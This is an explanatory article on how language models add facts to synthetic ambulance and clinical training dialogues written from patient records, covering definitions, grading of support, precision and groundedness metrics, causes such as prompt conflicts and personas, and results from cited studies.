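# Unsupported facts in synthetic training dialogues written by language models

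## Writing dialogue from a record, and what counts as an added fact

A synthetic dialogue is a conversation in which a language model has written every speaker's lines. Developers use such dialogues to train other models, mainly in fields where recordings of real conversations are hard to get. Medicine is a leading example. A model that listens to an ambulance crew and suggests a diagnosis must be trained on many conversations. Ambulance services seldom have recordings they can share, but they do keep records, so the developer gives a language model a record and asks it to write a conversation that might have gone with the record.

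The process starts with a source record, such as a patient's chart or an electronic patient care report (ePCR), which an ambulance crew completes for each patient. The generated conversation is longer than the record and often contains things that the record does not. Some of these additions are harmless, such as a greeting. Others are medical facts with no basis in the record, such as a drug allergy, and they can appear even when the prompt forbids them.

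### Why developers generate dialogues

Privacy is the usual reason for using synthetic clinical dialogues. *A Typology of Synthetic Datasets for Dialogue Processing in Clinical Contexts* (2025) describes real clinical conversations as very difficult to obtain, even by the standards of medical language research. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), a survey of models trained on generated text, notes that text about no real patient can be shared without the consent and de-identification work that real conversations require. The privacy gain is smaller when a dialogue is written from a real patient's chart, and the survey warns that synthetic notes as useful as real ones may carry real privacy risks.

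Dialogues between people are also scarce. According to Apartsin and Aperstein, the carefully annotated collections that pair consultations with notes hold between tens and a few hundred encounters, all from primary care. In *EMSDialog*, Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a diagnosis model for ambulance crews and had 149 dialogues between people, covering nine diagnoses. They call these dialogues real, but their own overview of datasets lists both source collections as role-play. They generated 4,414 dialogues from ePCRs covering 43 diagnoses.

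The other expense is labelling, but a record often comes with its label, so nobody has to pay a clinician to read the dialogue and supply one. An ePCR, for example, names the treatment protocol the crew followed, which serves as a diagnosis. Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, paid an average of $0.20 for each chatbot reply that a person labelled and under $0.01 for each labelled reply that GPT-4 generated. This is only a rough guide to the price gap, because those people were crowd workers checking replies on general topics, and clinicians cost more.

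The developer writes a prompt that contains the record, directions about length, speakers and style, and often a grounding instruction, which is a sentence such as "no extra facts" that limits the generator to the record. The generator returns a dialogue, which some pipelines compare with the record and send back for revision. The developer then pairs the finished dialogue with the label from the record and fine-tunes a second model, often a much smaller one, on thousands of such pairs.

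All of this assumes that the dialogue and the record agree. Apartsin and Aperstein write that the source defines the intended facts and the generator only puts them into language. This is better read as a requirement than as an observation, since their survey also lists hallucination and omission rates among the things to measure. Nearly all of the survey's thirteen case studies test their models on held-out synthetic text, which cannot expose an error that the training and test dialogues share.

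People also train with generators of this kind. A patient simulator is a language model that plays a patient from a written profile, answering one question at a time. *Sim911* (2024) uses a similar idea to simulate emergency calls for trainee 9-1-1 dispatchers.

### Four ways to differ from the record

In an invented example, the source record describes a 67-year-old man with chest pain that began 30 minutes ago. He has hypertension and takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. The crew measured a blood pressure of 158/92, a pulse of 104 and an oxygen saturation of 94%, and gave him 324 mg of aspirin. The record contains these ten facts, and its allergy field is blank.

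Suppose a language model turns this record into a dialogue with twelve medical facts. Nine come from the record, but the patient also mentions three that don't: a penicillin allergy, pain in his left arm and his father's heart attack. The dialogue also leaves out the lisinopril listed in the record.

An **added fact** is a factual statement in the dialogue that the source record neither states nor implies. The allergy, the arm pain and the father's heart attack are all added facts. A patient's statement that they have no allergies would be one too, because the blank allergy field could mean either that the patient has none or that nobody asked.

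A **contradiction** is a statement in the dialogue that conflicts with the source record. A pulse of 140 would be a contradiction, and so would the penicillin allergy if the allergy field read "no known drug allergies" instead of being blank.

An **omission** is a fact in the source record that the dialogue leaves out, in this case the lisinopril.

A **permitted invention** is made-up content that the task allows, such as a medic's name or a greeting. In one prompt, Ge and colleagues let the model improvise names but forbid it to fabricate vital signs, times, medications or findings. Which inventions are permitted depends on the task. Ambulance crews may ask a patient his birthday to check whether he is alert, so a realistic dialogue needs an answer. Any date that fits the man's age of 67 is acceptable, unless the developer is training a model to extract dates of birth, in which case the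 invented date is an error. The developer has to decide which inventions are permitted before anyone counts added facts.

Suppose the developer wants a model that fills in the record from the conversation. In the training pair, the patient mentions a penicillin allergy but the allergy field in the target form is blank, which trains the model to ignore allergies. The target form also lists lisinopril, which never came up in the conversation, so the pair trains the model to record drugs that nobody mentioned.

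### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Much of the older research on this problem concerns automatic summarization and uses different terms. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) define a hallucination as any span of a summary that the source document does not support. They distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material that the document lacks. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count as hallucinations.

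Later papers tend to simplify the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use "intrinsic" for text that contradicts the source and "extrinsic" for text that nobody can verify against it. These definitions match the distinction between contradictions and added facts, but Maynez and colleagues defined "intrinsic" more broadly in 2020. One of the summaries they examined calls the politician Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London. The source article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty but doesn't confirm that he ever held the office. They class the error as intrinsic because it rearranges material from the article, whether or not the article rules it out. A dialogue based on the chest-pain record could contain a similar mistake. The record shows only that the crew gave the patient a dose of aspirin. If the patient in the dialogue says that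 he takes aspirin every day, the error is intrinsic in the 2020 sense because it reuses "aspirin" from the record, but it is an added fact, not a contradiction.

Logical notation helps to distinguish contradictions from added facts. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) write R ⊨ c when a reference text R gives sufficient evidence for a claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c when R contradicts c. If R is the source record, c is a contradiction when R ⊨ ¬c, and an added fact when neither R ⊨ c nor R ⊨ ¬c holds. Neither definition depends on whether c is true in the world.

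In summarization that separate question matters a good deal. One model in the 2020 study put the year 2016 into a summary of an article about the London mayoral election. The article did not give the year, and the model had it right. Maynez and colleagues argue that additions of this sort are acceptable when background knowledge bears them out, while noting that the field has no consensus on the point. (Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their study were wrong, but those models predate the current generation by years.)

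The argument does not apply well to dialogues written from patient records. A reader can look up the year of an election but not whether an unnamed 67-year-old man is allergic to penicillin, so the record is the only available check on facts about the patient. Valjakka and colleagues mainly object that benchmarks for general question answering penalize correct additions, but they accept that faithfulness to the source is often the right target when a task supplies its own evidence.

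### Four grades of support

Whether a record "implies" a statement is often a matter of degree. Ge and colleagues evaluated their dialogues with LLM judges, which are language models prompted to assess another model's text. The judge's prompt defines four grades of support for each medical claim. The examples in the table come from the invented record.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
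| Exact | The record contains the claim explicitly | His pulse is 104 |
| Equivalent in meaning | The record contains the same concept in other words | He has high blood pressure (record: hypertension) |
| Inferable | A reader can deduce the claim from the record | He is over 65 |
| None | The record does not support the claim | He is allergic to penicillin |

The top three grades count as support, and most of the problems come from "inferable". The prompt requires these claims to be deducible from the ePCR alone, but it also describes the grade as "clinical inference; not a guess". These conditions conflict because clinical inference relies on medical knowledge that is not in the ePCR.

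A reader can work out by arithmetic that the patient is over 65. To infer that his pulse is fast, the reader must also know that the normal resting range for adults ends at about 100. A paramedic might think it safe to infer that he has no aspirin allergy, because the crew gave him aspirin and crews normally ask first, but a stricter reader would point out that the allergy field is blank. Pain in his left arm would be a guess, even though it is common in heart attacks and the aspirin suggests that the crew suspected one. It is hard to say exactly where in this series the statements stop being implied by the record.

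*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the middle of the series its own category. It calls a sentence "out-dependent" if the source document implies it only when combined with outside knowledge. For example, one summary credits the golfer Jack Nicklaus with winning the Masters, based on an article in which he only wears a green jacket. Whether this looks like a paraphrase or an unsupported claim depends on how well the reader knows golf. Across 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries, about 9% were out-dependent on average, while about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were hallucinations. The two figures cover different sets of models, but they are close enough that the decision whether to count out-dependent sentences as errors could substantially change a reported error rate. Clinical records probably lead to more disputed cases, since so much of their content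 is numbers and drug names that mean little without medical training.

People disagree about these cases even after training and discussion. In Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, annotators marked hallucinations in summaries, with "benign" as a label for additions that common sense or world knowledge supports and "questionable" for cases on which readers may differ. Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.748 for the clear classes. It fell to 0.58 once "questionable" became a class of its own. The choice of boundary even changed which model came out best. Counting only clear, unwanted hallucinations, GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, with 39% of summaries affected against 44%. Counting the questionable and benign ones too, GPT-3.5-Turbo did better, with 62% against 66%. (The rates are this high because Bao and colleagues picked summaries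 on which automatic detectors disagreed.)

### Counting concepts and counting utterances

Once every claim has a grade, scoring is a matter of counting, but the unit makes a large difference. One option is to count concepts, meaning medical items that a program or a person can extract and compare, such as a symptom, drug, finding or procedure. Concept precision is the share of the dialogue's concepts found in the record, and concept recall is the share of the record's concepts found in the dialogue. Treating each fact in the invented case as one concept gives:

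- precision = 9/12 = 75%
- recall = 9/10 = 90%

Added facts lower precision, and omissions lower recall. A contradiction lowers both, as long as the comparison includes values. If the dialogue gave the pulse as 140, the wrong value would match nothing in the record and the right value would match nothing in the dialogue, so precision would drop to 8/12 (67%) and recall to 8/10 (80%).

The dispute over what counts as "inferable" affects these numbers. Suppose the dialogue also mentioned that the patient's pulse is fast and that he has no aspirin allergy. A lenient grader would accept both facts and report a precision of 11/14 (79%), while a strict grader would reject both and report 9/14 (64%).

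The other common measure, groundedness, is the share of utterances whose medical claims are all supported by the record. An utterance with no medical claims counts as grounded. Suppose the original dialogue has 30 utterances, 12 of which carry one medical fact each. The other 18 are greetings, questions and instructions, so they all count as grounded.

| Unit of counting | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
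| Concepts | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Utterances that contain a medical claim | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| All utterances | 27 of 30 | 90% |
| All utterances, if one of the 30 contains all three added facts | 29 of 30 | 97% |
| Whole dialogues | 0 of 1 | 0% |

The three added facts are the same in every row. Adding small talk raises the score, and so does putting several added facts in one answer. A longer dialogue also scores higher. If the same twelve facts were spread over 120 utterances, groundedness would be 117/120, or 97.5%. That length is realistic, since the prompts in *EMSDialog* ask for at least 100 to 150 sentences. The last row applies the strict rule that Valjakka and colleagues formalize, under which a text fails if it contains a single unsupported claim.

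The missing lisinopril does not affect any score in the table. Only recall registers it.

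## How added facts get into the dialogue

The dialogue in the chest-pain example includes a penicillin allergy, pain in the left arm and a family history of heart attack, none of which are in the record. Such additions come partly from the prompt, which can call for more content than the record contains even while forbidding additions. They also come from how language models write speech, such as by adding the symptoms that usually go with a diagnosis. Researchers have directly measured the effects of output length and the patient's persona. Most of the other causes are inferred from the prompts and the kinds of additions found.

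### Conflicting clauses in the prompt

Ge and colleagues published the full prompts for their ambulance dialogues. One prompt plans the conversation, another writes it and a third edits it. Several instructions in the planning and writing prompts are hard to follow together.

| Clause that limits the facts | Clause that pulls the other way | Effect on the chest-pain record |
|---|---|---|
| Use only facts from the ePCR | Write at least 100 to 150 sentences | Ten facts have to fill the whole conversation |
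| Support each step of the plan with a passage from the ePCR | Include every topic | The physical examination is a required topic, but the record has no examination findings |
| Do not fabricate vital signs, times, medications or findings | Improvise names and make the conversation realistic | The model has to decide where improvising stops |

The list of things the model must not fabricate leaves out family history, so only the general rule about using ePCR facts covers the father's heart attack.

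The simplest prompt in the study has no list of topics and requires a realistic conversation of at least 100 to 150 sentences, written strictly from the ePCR with "no extra facts". Even this prompt can't be followed exactly, because a realistic crew will use names and the prompt makes no exception for them.

The same kind of conflict occurs outside dialogue. Fatehi, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR*, generate clinical notes from coded health records. Their prompt requires the treatment plan to be both grounded in the record and non-empty, so the model cannot meet both requirements when the record contains no plan.

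### Length

Suppose the chest-pain dialogue has three turns for each of the ten facts (a question, an answer and an acknowledgement) and another 30 for introductions, consent and instructions. At one sentence per turn, that makes 60 sentences, and the model still has at least 40 to write. It could fill them with repetition or small talk, but adding new medical detail is also easy. Real ePCRs also contain a free-text narrative, so the shortage of facts is usually less severe.

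The best controlled evidence on the effect of length comes from a different task. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people, varying only the requested length. They checked each claim in the biographies against Wikipedia and Google results. About 94.5% of the claims were correct at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. Accuracy fell less for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as viruses, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

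Zhao and colleagues then tested why accuracy fell. To see whether early mistakes lead to later ones, they planted an error in the first sentence and let the model continue. The later sentences were 91.2% correct, compared with 90.8% without the planted error. The amount of preceding text made no difference either. But accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several. They conclude that the model runs out of high-confidence facts and then generates less certain ones.

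We might expect the same from a source record, which contains far fewer facts. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) gives some support for this in image description. It varied how much of a description the prompt already contained, kept every prompt at four sentences, and found that models hallucinated more when the content was incomplete.

It is unclear whether length itself causes unsupported facts. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested answers written from source documents, using 50 concise answers, 50 verbose ones and GPT-5.1 as the judge. The concise answers scored as more faithful, but the verbose ones scored higher once the analysis adjusted for length. That adjustment matters less to a developer who has asked for 100 sentences, because the dialogue will be long either way. Errors could also make answers longer. *The Illusion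 of Progress* (2025), a study of hallucination detectors, found that wrong answers tend to be longer and suggests that models elaborate to keep a false statement coherent.

None of these experiments expands a short record into a much longer conversation. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) examines where hallucinations occur in long summaries, but even its longest summaries are at most 30% as long as their source.

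The ambulance data don't show a simple effect of dialogue length on added facts. Ge and colleagues' generator, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, averaged only 58 utterances per dialogue with the "no extra facts" prompt, well short of the minimum. NoteChat, an older method that they ran with the same model on the same records, averaged 182 utterances but had higher concept precision (86% against 71%, by automatic extraction). The two methods differ in much more than length, so length could still be a cause, but shortening the dialogue won't necessarily reduce added facts.

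### Required topics and blank fields

Ge and colleagues' style rules include two checklists that ambulance crews use to take a patient's history. S.A.M.P.L.E. covers signs and symptoms, allergies, medications, past history, last oral intake and the events before the emergency. O.P.Q.R.S.T. covers a pain's onset, what provokes or relieves it, and its quality, region, radiation, severity and timing.

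A crew that works through both lists will ask the chest-pain patient at least seven questions that his record cannot answer:

- whether he has allergies
- when he last ate
- what he was doing when the pain began
- what makes the pain better or worse
- what it feels like
- where it spreads
- how bad it is on a scale of 0 to 10

The style rules include a sample question about where a pain radiates. The left-arm pain in the dialogue could be an answer to that question.

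The blank allergy field doesn't show whether the patient has a drug allergy, since the crew may not have asked or he may not have been able to answer. In the notation of Valjakka and colleagues, let c be the claim that he has a drug allergy. A recorded "no known drug allergies" gives R ⊨ ¬c, while the blank gives neither R ⊨ c nor R ⊨ ¬c.

A single system can treat an unmentioned finding as unknown in one place and as absent in another. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system in which a language model talks to the patient while a separate probability model picks the questions and makes the diagnosis. The prompt for reading the patient's opening statement forbids inferring that a finding is absent because the patient didn't mention it. But when the researchers built the probability tables from about a million synthetic patient records, they counted most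 unlisted findings as absent. That is reasonable if a program generated the records and listed every positive finding, but much riskier with a form that a medic filled in during an emergency.

One of the three ways a generator can respond to a blank field is to have the patient say "I don't know", which adds no medical fact. This works for training a model to fill in records, because the answer matches the blank in the target form. But most 67-year-olds know whether they have a drug allergy. If the patient also doesn't know when he last ate or how much his chest hurts, he starts to sound confused, and in an emergency confusion is itself a clinical finding.

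Avoiding the topic also keeps added facts out of the dialogue, but the crew then skips a standard safety question. This may not matter much for a model that only predicts diagnoses, but a model that learns which questions to ask would learn to skip that one. Instead, the medic could ask the question and a bystander could interrupt before the patient answers, though this would look strange if it happened repeatedly.

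Inventing an answer produces the smoothest conversation. A reviewer would probably notice an invented penicillin allergy but could easily miss an invented "no allergies", because that reply is so ordinary.

A clinical note can avoid added facts by staying short. In their prompt, Fatehi and colleagues forbid the model to infer absent findings or invent details that only the patient could have reported. A physician who read a few of the notes found them readable, but often as sparse as the source records. A dialogue can't leave things out as easily, because one speaker's question usually needs a reply from another.

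Instructing a model to say "I don't know" doesn't fully prevent added facts either. Kesmen and colleagues tested their system on a patient simulator run by GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. The prompt told it to answer "I'm not sure" or "I don't know" when asked about anything outside the patient's profile, and not to invent symptoms. They report that the simulator still occasionally inferred a plausible answer from the rest of the profile. Their system may make this more likely, because it repeats a question when it gets no usable answer, giving the simulator a second chance to invent one.

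"Yes" answers about features missing from the patient's profile may have affected the diagnoses. Kesmen and colleagues ran six versions of the system on the same 50 cases and examined the 83 wrong diagnoses that the system was confident enough to give. In 41 of them (49%), the system had recorded more than two such answers. Failed consultations averaged 3.5 of these answers, compared with 1.3 in successful ones.

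The simulator is probably not responsible for all of these false answers. A model worded each question, the simulator replied and, if the reply was ambiguous, a model interpreted it. The simulator was the same in all six versions, yet the number of flagged misdiagnoses ranged from 4 to 11, so the models that handled the questions and replies probably contributed. The cases that failed may also have been harder. The count includes only false "yes" answers, so an invented "no" would not appear in it.

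### Natural speech and medical expectation

Real patients often volunteer details about relatives, earlier illnesses and what they were doing that morning, so a model needs to include such details to sound natural. Ge and colleagues' rules suggest that a bystander might add to the patient's medical history. In the chest-pain dialogue, the man's wife could mention his father's heart attack, which would make the scene more believable and add a cardiac risk factor.

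Some evidence suggests that added facts enter when the model turns a plan into dialogue. For 43 hand-checked cases, Ge and colleagues gave the model a correct list of the record's concepts and had it write a plan in a single pass. The plans had a concept precision of 98.4%. The finished dialogues for the same cases scored 91.1%, even though a program had compared them with the record and sent back errors. The comparison isn't exact, because the dialogues came from the normal pipeline, which extracts the concepts itself and makes some mistakes.

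Adding the rules about realism and history-taking nonetheless raised concept precision, from 71.3% to 73.6% with the simplest prompt and from 75.8% to 78.2% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The rules also forbid leading questions and stop patients from volunteering information, which could offset the pressure to invent facts. The experiment added all the rules at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the request for natural speech. Concept precision covers only medical items, so it would miss most non-medical backstory.

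Language models can also add symptoms because they are typical of a disease. This cause is separate from the demand for realism, although the two often affect the same lines of dialogue. Models are trained on many descriptions of heart attacks, which tend to include pain that spreads to the left arm. A model given a record with chest pain, hypertension and aspirin can therefore add the arm pain without any demand for realism. The answers that Kesmen and colleagues' simulator inferred from its profiles look like examples of this. If it happens often, the training dialogues will contain too many textbook cases, and a diagnosis model could learn to rely on symptoms that many real patients don't have.

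Some additions don't fit this explanation. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of patients with depression, which was tested on a program that recommends antidepressants. Human annotators found 109 unsupported items in 100 conversations. Most were incidental medicines, such as ibuprofen and vitamins, or minor complaints, such as headaches. These have little to do with depression in particular and look more like everyday filler.

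Added facts may also come from examples in the prompt. The sample output in Ge and colleagues' writing prompt describes a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath. A model working from the chest-pain record could copy the shortness of breath, and a reviewer might well accept it because the patient's oxygen saturation is 94%. Whether this happens in practice is unknown.

### Lay wording

Ge and colleagues' rules forbid patients and bystanders to use medical terms or doses, so the model has to reword the record in everyday language. It can safely replace "hypertension" with "high blood pressure" and "lisinopril" with "my blood pressure pill". But if the patient calls lisinopril "my heart pill", he implies that he has a heart condition, which is not in the record. Similarly, "my chest feels tight" describes a particular kind of pain, while the record lists only "chest pain".

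In a related test, Shawon and colleagues gave the same patient profiles to simulated patients with different levels of health literacy, all of them cooperative. GPT-4.1 played the patients, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 judged each medical concept they expressed. Patients with limited health literacy misstated 1.3% of the concepts from their profiles, compared with 0.3% for patients who spoke in precise clinical terms. The difference is based on very few cases, about eleven misstated concepts compared with three.

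Unsupported content, by contrast, was less common for the limited-literacy patients (0.3% of concepts) than for the precise speakers (1.0%), which Shawon and colleagues attribute to the denser medical vocabulary. Lay wording seems to distort facts in the record more than it introduces new ones.

Even an accurate paraphrase can lose information. The simulator might turn fluoxetine into "my morning pill" for "my nerves". That description fits many drugs, so a model trained to recover the exact drug name from it would have to guess. The antidepressant program's first choice of concept was correct for 82% of profile concepts with precise speakers but only 48% with limited-literacy patients.

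### Rewriting for style

Revision by a model can add unsupported facts to a draft that had none. Ge and colleagues' editing prompt includes the draft, the ePCR and two real conversations, and asks for a more realistic dialogue of at least 100 to 150 sentences. Unlike the writing prompt, it contains no instruction against inventing facts. One aim of the editing is to show things that the draft only states, which usually takes more detail. For example, "I have high blood pressure" might become "I've had high blood pressure since I retired", which adds a date of onset.

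In their own tests, adding the editing step to planning and writing made the dialogues more realistic and varied, while factual accuracy stayed about the same. They also compared ways of checking the edited dialogues. Concept precision was 94.3% when the model received a program's report of missing and added concepts, and 89.9% when it received only critiques of style.

With no checks at all, precision was about 88%, so style critiques did no worse than leaving the dialogue unchecked. The gap probably reflects errors that the concept check removed, rather than errors that rewriting for style introduced. The style critic was also told to look for invented facts, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting for style. An editor that never saw the record would probably do more harm, because it couldn't tell supported details from invented ones.

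### Personas

A developer can vary dialogues by giving the patient a persona, a set of instructions for personality and manner of speaking. Personas are associated with the largest measured differences in unsupported content. The figures below come from Shawon and colleagues' simulator, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge.

| Persona | Medical concepts expressed | Unsupported by the profile | Misstated |
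|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 952 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Distracted | 988 | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| Combative | 1,095 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Anxious about illness | 1,192 | 1.3% | 2.5% |

The distracted patient's rate is 25 times the cooperative patient's. The instructions call for a patient who drifts off topic, but a profile of about eight clinical features contains little to digress about. In the chest-pain case, such a patient might break off to mention the ibuprofen he took yesterday for his neck. Shawon and colleagues suggest that the combative patient made few errors because hostile replies tend to be short.

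Reply length doesn't fully explain the differences in unsupported content. The anxious patient averaged 65 words per reply and the distracted patient between 61 and 82, depending on the style of language, yet the rate of unsupported content was 1.3% for the anxious patient and 10.0% for the distracted one. The topics a persona encourages seem to matter more. The anxious patient kept returning to symptoms from the profile and more often misstated them. The true rates of unsupported content may be somewhat higher than the table shows, since the judge found only 76 unsupported items in conversations where human annotators found 109.

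Some personas call for added facts. Kesmen and colleagues define their overanxious patient as one who over-reports symptoms, so an extra symptom from that patient follows the instructions even though it contradicts or goes beyond the profile. They did not count unsupported statements by persona, but they compared diagnostic accuracy over the 50 cases. Of the diagnoses the system was willing to give, 81% were correct with a plain, cooperative patient and 79% with the overanxious one. Accuracy was 72% with a talkative patient, 71% with a dazed one, and highest, at 88%, with a distrustful patient who gave short answers and withheld information.

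## Ambulance dialogues generated under "no extra facts"

Ge and colleagues compared six ways of writing ambulance dialogues from the same electronic patient care reports. Four each used a single prompt that told the model to write strictly from the report, with "no extra facts". In a hand-checked sample, about a third of the medical concepts in the simplest prompt's dialogues had no match in the report. The share was a quarter for the best single prompt and 9% for a pipeline that checked and revised its own output.

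Every prompt included the grounding instruction, so the results show how much unsupported content remains with it, but not how much it prevents.

### The records and the six methods

The records come from one regional ambulance agency in the United States and date from 2017 to 2020. The researchers started with 35,926 de-identified ePCRs and dropped those without a diagnosis label. Each record has fields for the chief complaint, medical history, current medications, drug allergies, pain, vital signs, procedures and drugs given, as well as the medic's free-text note.

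The number of records left after this step is 4,417 in the paper's main description, 4,414 in its appendix and 4,411 in its evaluation. The largest figure probably comes from *DKEC* (Ge, Satpathy and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of diagnosis prediction that also used 4,417 ambulance records with 43 diagnoses. The difference of six records is too small to matter for any of the rates below.

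All six methods used Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model from 2025. The researchers ran it on their own hardware, so they didn't have to send patient records to an outside company. Newer models may well add fewer unsupported facts, but size alone doesn't seem to help. With the simplest prompt, Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with more than twice as many parameters, had a concept precision of 68.2%, against 71.3% for Qwen3-32B (both by automatic extraction). Parameter counts are a poor guide to ability across model families. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the base version of Qwen3-32B beat an older Qwen model with 72 billion parameters on 10 of 15 benchmarks.

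The plain prompt contains the record, a minimum length and formatting directions. The step-by-step prompt adds an instruction to reason before writing and one real ambulance conversation as an example. The researchers ran each prompt with and without their rules on realism and history-taking, which gives four single-prompt methods.

The fifth method, NoteChat, makes many model calls for each dialogue. Wang, Yao and colleagues (*NoteChat*, 2023) designed it to turn clinical notes and case reports into consultations. A program extracts a list of medical keywords from the note, and two copies of a model then play the physician and the patient and work through the whole list. A last step polishes the transcript. Under the original prompts, the physician must not ask anything that the note can't answer, so the dialogue should skip topics whose fields are blank. Ge and colleagues adapted the method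 with ambulance examples.

The sixth method is their own pipeline, with its separate prompts for planning, writing and editing and its automatic checks against the record.

### Concepts without a match in the record

A certified emergency medical professional reviewed the dialogues for 43 records, one for each diagnosis. A concept in the dialogue counted as supported if the record contained it, in the same or equivalent words.

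| Method | Concept precision | Concept recall | Left out, per ten concepts in the record | Unsupported, per ten concepts in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 67.69% | 64.71% | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Plain prompt with rules | 69.23% | 66.88% | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 68.15% | 66.09% | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Step-by-step prompt with rules | 74.91% | 68.56% | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| NoteChat | 80.12% | 74.21% | 2.6 | 1.8 |
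| Full pipeline | 91.06% | 82.80% | 1.7 | 0.8 |

The last two columns are calculated from precision (P) and recall (R). If a record has ten concepts, 10R of them appear in the dialogue. These make up a share P of the dialogue's concepts, so the dialogue has 10R/P concepts, of which 10R(1 − P)/P are unsupported. For the plain prompt, about 6.5 of the ten concepts appear, and the dialogue has about 9.6 concepts, of which about 3.1 are unsupported. These results are approximate because they treat the averages as if they described one typical dialogue.

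The invented chest-pain dialogue adds three details to a ten-fact record, which is about typical for the plain prompt. It omits only the lisinopril, much less than dialogues from that prompt typically leave out.

An unmatched concept isn't always an added fact. If a medic asks "Do you have any allergies?" and a bystander interrupts, the dialogue mentions allergies without claiming anything about the patient. The same goes for a medic who says "I'm going to listen to your lungs" when the record doesn't mention a chest examination. The rules include wording for this kind of remark. The share of unmatched concepts is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the share that are added facts. The size of the overestimate depends on whether the reviewer counted questions and routine procedures.

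Low recall is also not entirely a fault. When Wang and colleagues asked five medical practitioners how synthetic consultations fell short of real ones, one complaint was that they covered too much of the note, including details such as laboratory results that never came up in real conversations. An ambulance record probably has fewer such facts, since crew members often read vital signs aloud to each other, but a natural dialogue could still score below 100%.

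The reliability of the differences between methods depends on the sample size. If each dialogue contained 40 concepts, the 43 records would contain 1,720. The standard error of a precision near 68% would then be √(0.68 × 0.32 / 1,720), about 1.1 percentage points, and the difference between two methods would have a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way. Errors within a dialogue are probably related, which would widen that margin, but using the same records for every method would narrow it.

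By that calculation, the plain prompt, the plain prompt with rules and the step-by-step prompt are indistinguishable on precision. NoteChat and the full pipeline score 12 and 23 points higher than the plain prompt, differences much too large to be sampling noise.

The rules are the only element that the researchers added on its own. They raised human-rated precision by 1.5 points with the plain prompt and by 6.8 points with the step-by-step prompt. Automatic extraction over all 4,411 records gives gains of 2.3 and 2.5 points respectively, which is no sign that the rules work better when the model reasons first. The 6.8-point gain may therefore partly reflect the choice of 43 records for human rating.

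The automatic scores otherwise rank the methods in nearly the same order as the human scores, from 71.3% for the plain prompt to 93.7% for the full pipeline. The pipeline's automatic score is somewhat inflated, because the pipeline revises its dialogues using the same kind of extraction that produces the score. The human scores don't have this problem, and the pipeline is still well ahead on them.

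The automatic and human evaluations agree less on recall. Measured by automatic extraction, the rules lowered recall from 55.9% to 54.1% with the plain prompt and from 58.8% to 54.8% with the step-by-step prompt, but the human reviewer found small increases. A likely reason is that the rules forbid patients from using medical terms, and a person will recognize a lay description that a program misses.

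The human review also includes one dialogue each for respiratory distress, which accounts for 547 records (about 12% of the total), and allergic reactions, which account for only seven. This is a sensible way to cover every diagnosis, but it means the averages in the table don't describe a typical dialogue in the full dataset. All the records come from one agency, and crews elsewhere may write longer or shorter notes. A generator working from sparser records would have more gaps to fill.

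NoteChat's strong result here contrasts with its original evaluation. Using GPT-3.5, Wang and colleagues measured a concept precision of 48.2% for NoteChat, compared with 71.5% for GPT-4 with a single prompt. But they compared the generated dialogue with a conversation written by people, not with the source note, so a drug that appeared in the note but not in the human conversation would have counted against NoteChat. Their figure is therefore weak evidence of how often NoteChat adds facts.

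### Why groundedness is so much higher

The reviewer also judged the groundedness of every utterance from four of the six methods. Even the plain prompt scored above 80%, and the full pipeline scored close to 100%.

| Method | Groundedness | Average utterances per dialogue | Ungrounded utterances per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 80.76% | 58 | 11 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 87.08% | 60 | 8 |
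| NoteChat | 95.23% | 182 | 9 |
| Full pipeline | 99.23% | 114 | 1 |

(The last column multiplies the ungrounded share by the average length over the full dataset, so it assumes that the 43 sample dialogues were of normal length.)

Part of the gap between groundedness and precision comes from small talk, which raises only groundedness, as in the chest-pain example. Repetition has a similar effect. If three speakers mention the patient's chest pain in a total of ten utterances, all ten count as supported for groundedness, but chest pain counts only once for precision, which is calculated from distinct concepts.

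NoteChat scores eight points higher than the step-by-step prompt on groundedness, but its dialogues contain slightly more ungrounded utterances, about nine compared with eight, because they are three times as long. A developer who cares about the number of false statements a model will see in training would rank the two methods differently from one who looks only at the percentage.

Utterance length also affects groundedness. Utterances average 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the plain prompt and 8.5 with the pipeline, so a plain-prompt utterance has room for more claims, any one of which can make it ungrounded. This may partly explain why groundedness rose from 81% with the plain prompt to 87% with the step-by-step prompt, whose example shows the short turns of real speech, while precision barely changed.

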